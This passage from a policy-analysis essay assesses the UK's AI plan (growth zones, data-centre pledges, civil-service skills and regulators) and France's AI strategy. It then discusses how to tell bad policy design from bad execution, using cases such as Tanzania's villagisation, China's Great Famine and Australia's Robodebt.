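Both figures look doubtful. *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026) describes freedom-of-information replies reported by the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption. EuropeanPowell, a blogger who criticises the zones, advised on the group's report, but the most damaging statements come from DSIT. The government had announced that the North East zone was set to attract up to £20 billion. DSIT explained that this was an estimate of the extra investment needed to use the site's electricity supply, so it wasn't money anyone had committed.

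That £20 billion and the £8.2 billion announced for Lanarkshire add up to exactly £28.2 billion. This may be a coincidence, but an assessor should ask for a breakdown by zone.

The job figures have a similar problem. DSIT acknowledged that its estimate for the North East came from the developer. It used the same figure for South Wales and scaled it down to get 3,400 jobs for Lanarkshire. The government commissioned an outside estimate only for North Wales. A minister said that 1,200 of the North East's 1,600 direct jobs would be in construction, which leaves about 40 permanent jobs at each of ten data centres. The campaign group Foxglove, whose request led to some of these admissions, challenged the figures together with the *Financial Times*.

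It is also hard to tell what the North East designation changed. The ten data centres already had planning permission in March 2025, six months before the government announced the zone. A zone can still help such a project, for example by getting it electricity sooner, in which case the government could take credit for the time saved but not for the buildings.

The zones depend on many agreements, and the government seems to have left some of them until late. According to EuropeanPowell, half of the ten affected councils and devolved governments had no contact with the department's ministers or most senior officials before designation, apart from their formal applications. The government may be able to do without some local support. Alexander (2026), in *Inside the reality of Britain's data centre boom*, reports that its policies would give the largest projects a fast track past local objections.

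The plan depends on electricity, but new developments wait eight to ten years for a grid connection, according to Prolific North's *£8.2bn Scottish datacentre development running out of steam?*. DSIT set up a delivery unit to "broker" power, planning and customers for AI Growth Zones. The unit can bring people together, but if a network operator has no spare capacity, somebody has to build more or move the project up the queue.

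*Do AI Growth Zones Deliver Locally?*, by Dods Political Intelligence, gives a mixed initial assessment of the zones' delivery. Alexander finds that much of Britain's existing data centre capacity is unused, which is a reason to question the forecasts of demand. Some of that capacity is probably unsuitable for AI, so the finding doesn't prove that the zones are unnecessary. But megawatts built would be a poor measure of their success if the new capacity also went unused.

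### Lanarkshire

The Lanarkshire project has advanced even though a promise made about it has weakened. When the government announced the £8.2 billion complex in January 2026, it promised that on-site renewable energy would supply all its power. The developers are DataVita, a Scottish company, and CoreWeave, an American one that rents out AI computing.

Prolific North reports that the *Guardian* later obtained internal correspondence in which officials and developers acknowledged an "issue" with "power provision". The government replied that the site would connect to the national grid, but that renewables would still meet its needs "overwhelmingly". By August it was attributing this to "Scotland's low-carbon energy mix". An outsider could have checked the original promise by looking for wind turbines and solar panels, but almost any data centre on the Scottish grid could meet the new one.

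Still, the evidence for this project is much stronger than a pledge, because the project has a builder, a lender and a customer. The UK government's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment* announced in August 2026 that DataVita had obtained loans to expand one data centre and build another. According to the Scottish National Investment Bank, CoreWeave has contracted for the full capacity of both for 15 years. DataVita said that work was well advanced and that it would complete the first facility in 2026.

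But the loans cover less than 4% of the £8.2 billion, and taxpayers carry much of the risk. The National Wealth Fund, a public investor, guaranteed £202 million of the lending, and the Scottish National Investment Bank, also public, lent £35 million without a guarantee. Public bodies could therefore lose money on about £237 million of the roughly £300 million package, which ministers presented as a way to unlock private finance. That may be a sensible use of public money if banks wouldn't otherwise have lent, but the assessor should count the guarantee as public support.

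Scottish ministers could still affect the rest of the complex. In July the national council of the Scottish National Party, which governs Scotland, voted for a freeze on new data centres. The freeze could cover every project without planning permission, but ministers would decide its scope (Stan, 2026, *Scotland weighs datacentre freeze that could stall UK AI*). In August the Scottish economy secretary welcomed the Lanarkshire investment, so the two data centres with finance look fairly safe. Later stages are more exposed to a freeze. DataVita has applied for permission to build another data centre nearby (Scottish Construction Now, *DataVita submits plans for third data centre at Chapelhall*).

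### Private pledges, Loughton and Stargate UK

The government reported £68 billion of pledged investment since January 2025, citing its own analysis. A pledge is like a sum announced in a public budget, but a company can usually withdraw it without a legislature's approval. The money also doesn't pass through the government's accounts, so public spending auditors may never see whether it arrived.

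In March 2026 a *Guardian* investigation challenged pledges of this kind. According to the trade publication Capacity, the newspaper argued that some of the investments might not be new and that some of the promised jobs were unaccounted for. The best-known example was a site in Loughton, Essex, which the *Guardian* found was still a scaffolding yard, although the British company Nscale had promised to build the country's largest "sovereign" AI data centre there.

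A scaffolding yard doesn't prove that a project is failing, since building sites often have another use before construction starts. A worse sign came later, when Dina (2026), in *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale’s UK data centre before IPO*, relayed a *Telegraph* report that Microsoft had pulled out of the deal to be the site's main customer. Authorities had told Nscale not to expect electricity until the 2030s.

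Nscale replied that it was still committed to the site and was looking for other power sources and other British locations. It blamed an "unfortunate London-wide grid issue" and described its relationship with Microsoft as strong. Microsoft did not comment, and the *Telegraph* gave no reason for Microsoft's withdrawal, so the lack of power is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation.

OpenAI also apparently announced Stargate UK, its data centre project in Britain, without the basic check of visiting one of the key sites (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*). A company can learn a lot about a site from surveys and partners, so the lack of a visit matters less than a missing customer or grid connection. But it is a good reason not to count the project as delivered investment until OpenAI or a partner can show a lease, planning permission, a date for power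 and an order for chips.

Loughton is outside the five zones, and the government doesn't control what Nscale or Microsoft decides, so it would be unfair to treat every lost customer as a failure of the plan. But if ministers take credit for private pledges when companies make them, they can't disclaim responsibility when the pledges fall through. The fairest solution is for the government to publish a list of the pledges behind the £68 billion and update it each year with the amount spent on each.

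### Civil-service skills

To use AI in public services, departments need people who can buy it, build it and notice when it goes wrong. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, raised this in its report *Use of AI in Government* and followed up afterwards. DSIT wrote to the committee about the report's recommendations on 18 May 2026, according to the committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026). The committee wrote on 16 June to ask about progress on one of the recommendations.

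Mian (2026), the department's most senior official, replied on 14 July. The main aim is for digital, data and cyber specialists to make up 10% of the civil service by 2030, up from about 5% now. If the civil service stays the same size, the number of specialists would have to grow by about 17% a year to meet this aim.

The reply is fairly easy to check because it sets deadlines. Officials are due to publish a workforce strategy and launch a free training programme by the third quarter of 2026–27, and to reform specialists' pay by the fourth. If these are quarters of the financial year, the deadlines are the end of December 2026 and the end of March 2027.

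The 10% target is of limited use. Mian admitted that the government does not "have clear AI demand forecasts", so it's hard to tell whether 10% is too many specialists or too few. The percentage can also rise without any new skills. If a civil service of 500,000 people has 25,000 specialists and cuts 50,000 other jobs, the share rises from 5% to 5.6%. Departments could also raise it by relabelling existing posts as specialist ones. An assessor should therefore ask for the number of people in each specialism and the vacancies departments have failed to fill.

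Responsibility is also spread widely. The Government Digital Service, the central digital team, can monitor departments and offer help, but each department decides its own digital aims and investments. Pay is probably the weakest point, since training helps little if people leave for better-paid jobs as soon as they finish it.

The government has shown that it can hire specialists when it makes the effort. The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, some from leading AI companies, and has tested 30 advanced models. The government gave the institute £240 million and created a team to recruit AI specialists, which built up the institute's staff. The institute's success is better evidence of what recruitment requires than of what other departments are likely to achieve, since most probably can't expect as much help.

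### Support for regulators

British regulators mostly deal with AI within their own fields, such as medicines or finance. The government has given them £3.6 million through an AI Capability Fund and £8.9 million through a Regulators' Pioneer Fund. If a specialist costs £100,000 a year, the first fund would pay for 36 specialists for one year. A dozen regulators could hire three each, but the regulators would have to pay for them themselves in the second year.

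Some regulators have used their resources well. The medicines regulator has started the second phase of a sandbox for AI medical devices. The financial regulator has set up its own sandbox with Nvidia to give firms better data and technical help. Both sandboxes are running, unlike the government's own AI Growth Lab, a sandbox meant to cover the whole economy. When the government reported its progress in January 2026, it had only launched a call for evidence about the lab.

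It is too early to judge whether enforcement matches the plan's aims. The government has told regulators to publish plans for enabling "safe AI-powered innovation" and to report on them every year. Regulators could meet the innovation part of this requirement by listing sandboxes, but to show that they are also keeping people safe, they would need to report how many AI investigations they opened, how many they dropped and why. Without those figures, an assessor can't tell whether a regulator found few problems or stopped looking for them.

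The government's rules for data centres may leave even less to enforce, because regulators can't penalise a company for ignoring something it was only encouraged to do. The Data Centre Covenant, which the government published with the 2026 Budget, "encourages" operators to lower electricity bills and limit environmental damage, as Alexander reports.

### A new prime minister

The plan faced an early test of its durability when Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026 and quickly disbanded DSIT. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reports that by 22 July, eight days after Mian's letter to the committee, members of the Lords were asking what would happen to AI funding and strategy. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) reports that responsibility for technology policy is now scattered across the government.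 Burnham also scrapped Starmer's digital ID scheme, so programmes Starmer had backed could be cancelled even when they were under way.

AI kept a place near the top of government. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) announced a prime minister's AI taskforce under Lord Vallance. The growth zones also survived, since ministers announced the Lanarkshire finance a month after Burnham took office. Official language has become more cautious. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) reported Burnham's view that humans must always keep control of AI systems, whereas Starmer had emphasised growth.

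Some of the four actions are therefore more durable than others. Isambard-AI is already running, and CoreWeave's contract lasts 15 years. The promises on civil-service skills are less durable because the department that made them no longer exists. To follow them up, an assessor first has to find out who inherited each one.

### The British profile

The table gives verdicts on the plan as of early December 2026, based mainly on these four actions.

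| Criterion | Verdict | Main reasons | Where a fair assessor could disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable commitments | Mixed | The computing target has a number and a date, but the progress update doesn't define "met" | The action-by-action dashboard may deserve more credit |
| Agreements still needed | Weak | Developers face long waits for power and can lose customers | Lanarkshire has finance and a customer |
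| Agency capacity | Mixed | The AI Security Institute is strong, but regulators' extra funds are small | Some regulators may already have enough specialists |
| Money spent | Unclear | Most figures are commitments or pledges | Large sums may have reached suppliers without appearing in the update |
| Enforcement consistent with stated aims | Too early to judge | Regulators have only begun to plan their annual reports | Working sandboxes are some evidence that regulators are following the plan |
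| Outcomes | Promising but limited | Researchers have Isambard-AI, and hospitals are using AI | The previous government began some of this work |
| Durability | Fair | Computing and zones survived a new prime minister, but the department didn't | Scattering responsibility could help if more departments take AI seriously |

Hospitals provide the clearest example of AI in use. AI now assists with a third of chest X-rays in the National Health Service, or 2.4 million scans. DSIT credits this with speeding up diagnoses, but the scan count doesn't show by how much. Measuring that would require comparing waiting times at similar hospitals with and without the tools. The government's figure for workers' skills is further from measuring an outcome. It has delivered a million AI courses towards its goal of training 10 million workers, but one person can take several courses, so the number of workers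 trained may be much smaller.

The plan's weakest point is electricity for private data centres. Averaging the verdicts would hide this weakness, because good results in computing and hospitals would offset it. Electricity supply limits only part of the plan, since hospitals can use AI without waiting for a new data centre in Essex. Someone who cares mostly about public services could reasonably name the shortage of specialists as the weakest point instead.

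The energy regulator, the grid operators and the ministers who set their priorities are best placed to fix the electricity problem. The government could help by publishing each zone's expected connection date and the name of the official responsible for meeting it. If most of the dates fall before 2030, the verdict on agreements should improve. If they are similar to Loughton's, the government should stop describing the £28.2 billion as investment that the zones have generated.

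## Telling a bad plan from bad execution

Suppose the British government connects every AI Growth Zone to the grid by 2030, companies build the data centres, and most of the computers then sit idle for lack of customers. The government would have fixed the weakest point in its plan but gained very little. The mistake would have been planning for more data centres than Britain needed. Most of the seven criteria would not detect this, because they measure how well a government delivers its plan. The criterion on outcomes would show that something had gone wrong, but not what.

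Linder and Peters (1987), in *A Design Perspective on Policy Implementation*, made a similar complaint about implementation research as a whole. They thought the field had added little to the theory of policymaking beyond the lesson that nobody should take implementation for granted, and that it had encouraged people to blame administrators for failures that began with policymakers.

### Three ways to fail

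Linder and Peters distinguished three kinds of failure. In an implementation failure, a reasonable programme that could have worked never properly takes effect, because the people carrying it out resist it or make mistakes. In a design failure, the programme's measures don't fit the problem, so even the best officials couldn't make it work. Policy-makers may have been too ambitious, as with some American anti-poverty laws, or may have misunderstood the problem, as with some laws against crime.

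The third kind is a programme whose harmful side effects outweigh its benefits, whether or not it meets its goals. A welfare scheme might pay the right people but have eligibility rules that give couples a reason to live apart. Similarly, an AI plan could get data centres built but push up everyone else's electricity bills.

Linder and Peters suggested that implementation failure may be the least common of the three, though they were relying on judgement and had not counted cases. They wanted people to look at design first because correcting a plan on paper is much easier than changing how organisations behave once a programme is running. A minister who mistakes a design failure for an implementation failure may replace the head of an agency and give the successor the same impossible job.

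In 1983 the German sociologist Renate Mayntz explained how researchers can come to overlook a bad plan. To identify faulty administration, they need a fixed standard, so they treat the programme as given. Over time they can start to assume that the programme will succeed if officials carry it out as designed. Mayntz pointed out that perfect implementation won't achieve a policy's goals "if the programme takes the wrong approach". Anyone who classifies the commitments in an AI strategy and then checks whether each was met runs the same risk.

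### When ease of delivery becomes the goal

If researchers keep finding that difficult programmes fail, they may advise governments to choose easy ones. Linder and Peters saw this danger in Elmore's backward mapping, which starts from the official closest to the problem. They feared that governments would do whatever existing organisations could do with the least disruption.

Linder and Peters use the example of Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. Policy-makers chose social insurance partly because the government had experience of running it and expected it to be easier to administer. But Medicare makes patients pay part of their bills, and many older people can't earn more when those payments rise. Linder and Peters concluded that the problem was a programme badly matched to the people it was meant to help, not its implementation.

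Their criticism applies to planners who let an agency's habits determine their goals. It is less fair to planners who first set a goal, such as stopping the resale of smuggled chips, and then work back from the officer who inspects the data centre.

Linder and Peters defended setting goals that a government cannot yet achieve. They argued that being clear about goals at the start helps it avoid measures that conflict with them, and that a goal out of reach today can still guide gradual progress. They also warned that an easy programme can leave behind goods and services that make a better one harder to introduce. For instance, a government that buys chips because that is easier than training civil servants may later have to spend its budget on running the chips. But an ambitious plan that fails also uses up money and goodwill, so their argument is strongest when the first steps are useful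 even if the government never takes the rest.

### "Implementation is policy"

The distinction between plan and execution may be too clean. In *Good Policy, Badly Implemented* (2017), the British economics blogger Chris Dillow responded to people who defended Brexit and Universal Credit, a reform of welfare payments, as good ideas that were carried out badly. He asked how many major policies really fit that description and could find very few. He thought the Iraq war and the poll tax, a flat-rate local tax that Britain soon abandoned, were bad in principle, and that few people believed better execution would have redeemed them.

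His explanation was that "implementation is policy". On this view, a plan that nobody could carry out was a bad plan, because making policy is largely working through the details. When execution fails, the policy-makers have often neglected those details.

Dillow allowed for exceptions, including many government IT projects and individual learning accounts, a British scheme that subsidised adult training. But the learning accounts are hard to classify as a bad plan or bad execution. The government closed the English scheme in 2001 after widespread fraud by training providers. Officials could have policed the providers better, but the scheme's designers had let providers register with hardly any checks on quality.

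Dillow disagrees with Linder and Peters less than it seems, since both sides blame most failures on the plan. They differ over obstacles to delivery, and one way to settle such cases is to ask what the planners could reasonably have known. If developers already faced an eight-year wait for electricity when a government promised a data centre within three years, the promise was a design failure, because planners can be expected to ask the grid operator about the wait. If a key contractor unexpectedly goes bankrupt, the plan may still have been sound.

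### Four possible combinations

An assessor can begin a diagnosis with two questions: did the government carry out the plan as designed, and did the intended outcome happen?

| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Carried out as designed | The plan may have worked. Check what would have happened without it, and look for side effects. | The plan's theory is probably wrong, unless it had too little time or something outside it interfered. |
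| Not carried out as designed | Something else probably caused the outcome, or people improved on the plan. | The theory is untested. Find out why delivery failed and whether the planners should have expected it. |

A plan rests on a theory of how its measures will lead to the outcome, and a government can test that theory only by carrying out the measures. In the first phase of its AI strategy, France set aside €128 million for university courses below doctoral level and committed none of it, according to the Cour des comptes. If France then lacked AI specialists, the shortage would not show whether the courses would have helped.

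A bad outcome after poor execution can't show whether the plan was bad, because nobody has tried the plan. Even so, its supporters often say it would have worked if officials had done their jobs, and its opponents say it has failed. A good outcome after poor execution is just as easy to misread, because ministers will take credit for it.

Most programmes are only partly carried out, but the completed part can still be informative. Suppose the government in the earlier example wanted its 10,000 training places to produce 8,000 extra workers who use AI in their jobs, but the colleges train only 4,000 people. Six months later, half of them use AI at work, compared with 30% of similar workers who didn't get a place. The course therefore made a difference for 20% of the trainees, or 800 people, which is 7,200 short of the goal.

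If the 6,000 missing trainees had benefited at the same rate as the others, filling every place would have added 1,200 AI users and still left the programme 6,000 users short of its goal. The weak course, or the unrealistic goal, therefore accounted for five times as much of the shortfall as the unfilled places.

### Why AI didn't spread through French business as planned

The second phase of the French strategy, from 2023 to 2025, was supposed to spread AI through the economy. The auditors concluded that the expected acceleration did not happen and that support for businesses wanting to adopt AI had been very modest.

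The main support was IA Booster, a programme for small and medium-sized firms run by Bpifrance, the public investment bank. It offered free online training, then two paid stages in which consultants looked for uses of AI in the firm and planned how to introduce one. About 700 firms began the first paid stage. The consultants found simple, cheap uses in every case, but only about 120 firms went on to the second paid stage. The government never funded a further stage that would have helped firms try out the uses they had chosen.

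Delivery explains little of this, because IA Booster had spent three quarters of its money by June 2025. The size of the budget explains more. The government cut the programme from €25 million to €10 million in 2023, but even the original €25 million would have paid for only about 2,300 firms to start the process at the same cost per firm. That is fewer than 2% of the roughly 150,000 French firms in the programme's size range.

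The larger problem was the design. France 2030, the investment plan that paid for this phase, favoured companies that supply technology over those that might use it. When officials cut IA Booster, they reasoned that investing in promising AI start-ups would spread the technology faster. The theory was coherent, but the first phase had already given some reason to doubt it. The government had run about a dozen "AI challenges", in which developers built AI tools for companies and public bodies. An official evaluation found that these organisations adopted the tools in only about one case in ten.

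A second programme does look like a delivery failure. In April 2024 the government announced €27 million for partnerships between suppliers and users of generative AI, but it awarded nothing until the summer of 2025, too late to affect the results much. Yet the two programmes together had only €37 million, or 3.5% of the phase's budget. Even with perfect delivery, business adoption would have been a minor part of a strategy that was supposed to focus on it.

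The strategy therefore failed mostly because of its design, in which the measures didn't match the aim. The budget cut and, to a smaller extent, delays made the failure worse. This doesn't prove that funding suppliers can't spread AI, because many of those programmes started one to three years late and haven't had time to show results. Firms may also have been slow to adopt AI for reasons outside the strategy. Companies often get their AI tools through a cloud provider, and only 30% of French companies used cloud computing in 2024, compared with 45% in Germany and over 70% in the Nordic countries.

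Measuring the outcome is difficult too. When the government launched a new adoption plan in July 2025, it said 13% of small and mid-sized firms had adopted AI. A Bpifrance survey a month earlier found that 32% of the leaders of such firms were using it. The auditors also cite a Microsoft report that places France among the five countries where overall AI use is most widespread, which they attribute partly to informal channels. Workers who use chatbots without telling their employers add to measured AI use, but little of that use can be credited to the strategy.

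### Whether the strategy caused the French rise

France did much better in research and start-ups. It climbed from 13th to fifth in the Global AI Index between September 2024 and September 2025. It now has more than 4,000 AI researchers, and its AI start-ups have doubled since 2021 to over 1,000. In early 2023 it had one company working on generative AI models like ChatGPT, and about ten within months.

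The dates rule out some explanations. In another ranking, by Stanford, France rose from fifth in 2021 to third in 2023 for research, training and infrastructure. The second phase's largest programme, the university clusters, can't have caused that rise, because the state didn't commit any money to them until November 2024. The first phase is a more likely cause. It paid for four AI institutes, which brought together more than 500 researchers, and for the Jean Zay supercomputer, which opened in 2019.

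The link to start-ups is weaker. The main funding call for generative AI had paid out €9 million by June 2025, while French AI start-ups raised nearly €2 billion in 2024 alone. The government may also have helped in other ways. France's national AI coordinator met many founders before they had created their companies or decided where to base them, and the auditors credit the funding call with encouraging other investors. But investors in many countries were investing heavily in AI after ChatGPT came out, and France already had strong mathematicians and large American research labs. The founders of Mistral, its best-known AI company, came from Google DeepMind and Meta.

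The strategy probably helped researchers and may have helped some start-ups. A more precise judgment is difficult because the government did not thoroughly evaluate either of the first two phases before starting the third, and the auditors think it is too early to judge the lasting effects. Comparing universities that narrowly won funding with those that narrowly missed it would be a useful but imperfect test. Paris-Saclay, a leading science university, failed to get one of the four institutes in 2019, but the strategy later paid for AI professorships there, so it is not an example of what happens without support.

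### What to ask about motives and knowledge

The French planners seem to have made an honest mistake. Howlett, Leong and Legrand (2025) warn in *Bad Public Policy* against assuming that policy failures are always honest mistakes. They complain that policy research usually takes for granted an honest government, a cooperative public and a process that serves the public interest. They think bad policy is the more common result where these conditions are missing, including in democracies.

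Some policies are bad because they rest on very incomplete knowledge, or because they are made to benefit special interests or the decision-makers themselves. Some are malicious, such as those meant to punish opponents. Secrecy makes bad policies hard to detect, and excluding people from decisions makes it easier to ignore their interests. Even a well-meant policy can fail because the people it is aimed at cheat, or follow its rules in ways that defeat its purpose.

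Howlett and colleagues call these problems "inherent vices" of policy-making. Other researchers often blame bad policy on a lack of capacity, for example when officials are paid so little that they take bribes. If Howlett and colleagues are right, more staff and better data won't always improve an agency's policies, because some of the people involved don't want a better result. How common bad policy is depends partly on how far a policy must fall short to count as bad, but their argument is still a good reason to investigate motives as well as competence.

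Motives are hard to prove, so assessors should start with questions they can answer from documents. Who would gain if the government carried out the plan in full, and did they help to write it? Whom did officials leave out? Did officials record a reason for each large choice at the time, and does that reason still make sense if the main beneficiary is ignored? The French decision to favour start-ups benefited start-ups and their investors, but the auditors report a public reason for it, and a mistaken theory is enough to explain the decision. A policy can also be good even if the people who lobbied for it were selfish.

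The assessor should also ask how companies could exploit the plan. The French auditors saw a high risk that subsidies for adopting AI would go to firms that would have bought it anyway. A government can reduce this risk by paying only for uses that firms haven't yet tried, but it then has to check what they were already doing.

It is easier to establish what evidence the planners had that their measures would work, and what had happened when someone tried them before. In 2021 French officials consulted scientists widely about a major research programme, and generative AI did not emerge as a priority. That gap is forgivable because few people anywhere foresaw ChatGPT. Starting the second phase without evaluating the first is harder to excuse, because officials could have asked why so few organisations had adopted the tools built for them.

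The same question applies to the adoption plan of July 2025, part of the strategy's third phase. The government wants 80% of small and mid-sized firms to use AI by 2030, and one measure pays 40% of the cost of consultants' diagnoses, much as IA Booster did. The national AI coordinator's team had already concluded that IA Booster's approach couldn't be scaled up. An assessor should ask why officials expect a different result before judging how well they deliver the new diagnoses.

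## Whether competent execution of a misguided plan is worse

A misguided plan is one that would do more harm than good if officials carried it out in full. When a government adopts one, delivering it well may make things worse. The simple argument for this goes:

1. A misguided plan does harm in proportion to how much of it officials carry out.
2. Competent officials carry out more of a plan than incompetent ones.
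3. So competent officials do more harm when the plan is misguided.

If this is right, an assessor who gives a government credit for every finished action may be praising it for doing damage. The conclusion follows from the premises, but neither premise is always true.

### Where the premises fail

Incompetent officials tend to carry out the easy parts of a plan, and safeguards are often among the hard parts. Suppose a government wants software to decide benefit claims, with trained staff checking every refusal. At full scale, the software would wrongly refuse 10,000 people a year and the staff would correct 7,000 of those decisions, leaving 3,000 people wrongly refused. A struggling agency gets the software running for 60% of claims but never hires the staff. It leaves 6,000 people wrongly refused, twice as many as a competent agency would, although it has carried out much less of the plan.

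Harm doesn't always rise in proportion to execution either. If a government plans twelve data centres on a river that can safely cool only eight, all the harm comes from the last four. A government that manages to build only seven does the river no damage. In a case like this, competence is even more dangerous than the simple argument suggests, because poor execution prevents the harm entirely instead of just reducing it.

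Unfinished work can also be worse than finished work. If officials clear homes for a power line and then run out of money, people lose their homes without anyone gaining electricity. An assessor therefore needs to know which parts of a plan cause harm, which parts limit it, and how far officials have got with each.

### How long a mistake lasts

The simple argument also leaves out how long the plan runs. A bad plan does harm until somebody stops it, so a government that carries out less of the plan can still do more total harm if it takes longer to notice the mistake.

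| Execution | Share carried out | Years until correction | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent, soon corrected | 100% | 1 | 100 |
| Bungled, exposed late | 40% | 4 | 160 |
| Bungled, exposed earlier | 40% | 2 | 80 |
| Competent, exposed late | 100% | 4 | 400 |

Total harm is the yearly harm at full execution, times the share carried out, times the years until correction. Bungling is worse whenever its share times its years comes to more than the same product for competent execution. At 40% execution, the break-even point is two and a half times as long. (This assumes that the share stays constant and that the harm stops when the government drops the plan.)

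A bungled plan may well last longer, because its supporters can blame the people who ran it. Competent execution removes that excuse.

Small harms are also harder to notice. If the number of complaints about an agency normally varies by 50 from year to year, an extra 100 will probably stand out, but an extra 40 may look like an ordinary bad year.

But competent officials can also keep a bad plan going. They may be good at managing the press or at recruiting companies that profit from the plan and will defend it. If they are good enough at this, the result is the last row of the table, by far the worst. So it matters a great deal whether a government is also good at finding its own mistakes.

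### When nobody knows whether the plan is misguided

Governments don't usually adopt plans that they know to be misguided, and their critics aren't always right. Suppose a plan, fully carried out, would yield a gain *g* with probability *q*, and would otherwise do harm *b*. If officials carry out a share *s* of it, and gains and harms both rise in proportion, the expected result is:

*s* × [*qg* − (1 − *q*)*b*]

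More competence means a higher *s*, which helps only if the part in square brackets is positive, which it is when *q* is greater than *b*/(*g* + *b*). If the possible harm is three times the possible gain, *q* must be above 0.75.

For example, suppose full execution produces a gain of 100 if the plan is good and a harm of 300 if it is bad. If the plan has a 70% chance of being good, the expected value of full execution is 70 minus 90, or −20, and raising the share delivered from 40% to 80% would double the expected loss from 8 to 16. At an 80% chance, the expected value is 80 minus 60, or +20, and the same increase in delivery would double the expected gain. A small disagreement about how likely the plan is to be good can therefore reverse the case for delivering it well.

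A government can justify trying riskier plans if it is able to stop them early. If it could notice its mistake and stop after a third of the harm, *b* would fall from 300 to 100, and *q* would only have to be above 0.5.

That doesn't work for harm that is irreversible and comes all at once. Suppose a competent government would reach the irreversible step in two years and an incompetent one in five, and it takes three years to discover that the plan is a mistake. Only the incompetent government finds out in time. Delay helps in such cases, though a competent government could get the same benefit by scheduling a review before the step it can't undo.

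A government that can carry out a bad plan competently is still competent after it drops the plan. Suppose two governments drop the same bad plan after a year, when one has carried out all of it and the other 40%. The first has done 60 units more harm. But if their next plan is a good one, worth 300 units when fully carried out, the first will gain 180 more from it at the same completion rates. The next plan could also be worse than the last, though, and a new government may use the same staff for purposes the previous one would have hated.

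### Planned villages in Tanzania

The American political scientist James Scott studied some of the worst government plans of the twentieth century in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). He argued that a full-scale disaster requires four things:

- The state has simplified and recorded society, for example with maps and population registers, so that officials can manage it from the centre.
- The planners have an uncritical faith in scientific and technical progress, which Scott calls high modernism.
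- An authoritarian government is willing to use its full power to impose the plan.
- Society is too weak to resist.

The first of these most resembles competence, and Scott considers it an ordinary tool of modern government, as necessary for public health and welfare as for tyranny. By his account, competence alone doesn't cause a disaster, though incompetence may prevent one.

Tanzania is the best case for the simple argument. In the 1970s President Julius Nyerere's government moved most of the rural population into planned villages, where it hoped to provide schools and clinics and to modernise farming. Nyerere reported that about 13 million people were living in 7,684 villages and that some 70% of the population had moved in about three years. Many farmers ended up on poorer soil, or too far from their fields to guard the crops. Crowding people and livestock together often helped disease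 spread.

Scott argues that the policy was "far less destructive than the theory" because the state was relatively weak and unwilling to use Stalin's methods, and because the peasants used tactics such as running away, smuggling and working slowly.

Ethiopia's military government began a similar programme in 1985 with far more force, and claimed to have resettled 4.6 million peasants within about a year. Scott describes the pace as far more brutal and thinks it contributed to the rebellions that later overthrew the regime. The comparison fits the simple argument only loosely, because Ethiopia's rulers were also using resettlement to suppress dissent.

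Like the struggling benefits agency in the earlier example, Tanzanian officials carried out the most harmful part of the plan and dropped the parts that would have limited the harm. Nyerere had originally wanted people to move by consent and run their own villages. Instead, officials competed to report the largest numbers, and a few truckloads of angry people left beside some surveyors' stakes counted as a village. One official gave up a more selective approach because other regions were reporting that they had almost finished. Villagers had also been promised the power to elect village councils, but mostly did not get it in practice.

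Scott doesn't think better officials could have rescued the plan. In his view, even with more time and skill, the government could never have gathered enough local knowledge about soils, floods and crops to resettle a whole country from the centre. Careful execution would probably have been less cruel, but the villages would still have been in the wrong places.

### Grain quotas in China

Between 16.5 million and 45 million people died in China's Great Famine of 1959 to 1961. The government controlled the whole food supply and took grain from the countryside to feed the cities, to export and to store. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) found in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* that the countryside as a whole still had enough to eat. After the government took its share of the 1959 harvest, rural areas kept about 2,300 calories per person per day, almost three times the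 804 they estimated people needed to survive.

The food was in the wrong places. Death rates were higher in regions that produced more food per person, which is the opposite of what one would expect in a famine. The researchers' explanation is that the government set each region's quota in advance, based on past harvests, and took a larger share from productive regions. It couldn't easily adjust the quotas when the harvest failed. A made-up example shows how this can starve the richer of two regions with equal populations:

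| | Richer region | Poorer region |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 200 | 120 |
| Quota set in advance | 90 | 10 |
| Expected to be left | 110 | 110 |
| Actual harvest, 15% lower | 170 | 102 |
| Actually left | 80 | 92 |

If each region needs 85, people in the richer one starve, even though the two regions together have 172 left and need only 170. Cutting the richer region's quota by 5 would prevent this.

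Meng and colleagues estimate that this mechanism accounts for 32% to 43% of the deaths. The estimate is rough and doesn't rule out other causes, such as the political zeal of provincial leaders. Official harvest figures from the period are unreliable, so the researchers estimated harvests from weather, land and other data that officials had less reason or opportunity to falsify. They found the same pattern when they used the 1990 census to see where unusually few people born around the famine had survived.

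This government was competent at collecting grain and at stopping peasants from leaving or storing their own food, but incompetent at finding out how much they had grown. The researchers attribute that failure to weak state capacity and political tensions. The government would probably have killed fewer people if it had been worse at collecting grain or better at measuring the harvest.

The quotas may also have caused mass starvation only past a threshold. The government had used a similar policy earlier in the 1950s without mass starvation, but the policy became deadly when output per person fell by 15% in a year. It is therefore unsafe to infer from a few good years that a plan is sound.

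The government didn't respond systematically until the summer of 1960, when many of the victims had already died. It ended the famine in 1961 by sending large amounts of grain back to the countryside. It blamed the weather and corrupt local officials, and let peasants punish local leaders. The central quota system survived largely unchanged, as one would expect if people blame a bad plan's failure on bad execution. But the share of grain output that the government took fell from a peak of almost 30% to about 10% by 1965. The lower quotas may be one reason China had no more famines, which gives some support to the simple argument's first premise.

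### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme used an automated system to find people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. The system took a person's income over a longer period from tax records, divided it evenly into fortnights, and compared the result with the income the person had reported while claiming.

Averaging a year's income works only for people who earn a steady amount. Suppose a student earns A$13,000 in six months, then loses the job and claims benefits for the next six. Averaging gives an income of A$500 in each of the year's 26 fortnights. The student correctly reported earning nothing while on benefits, but appears to have hidden A$500 in each of those fortnights.

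In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia found that the Commonwealth had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this from 381,000 of them, partly through private debt collectors.

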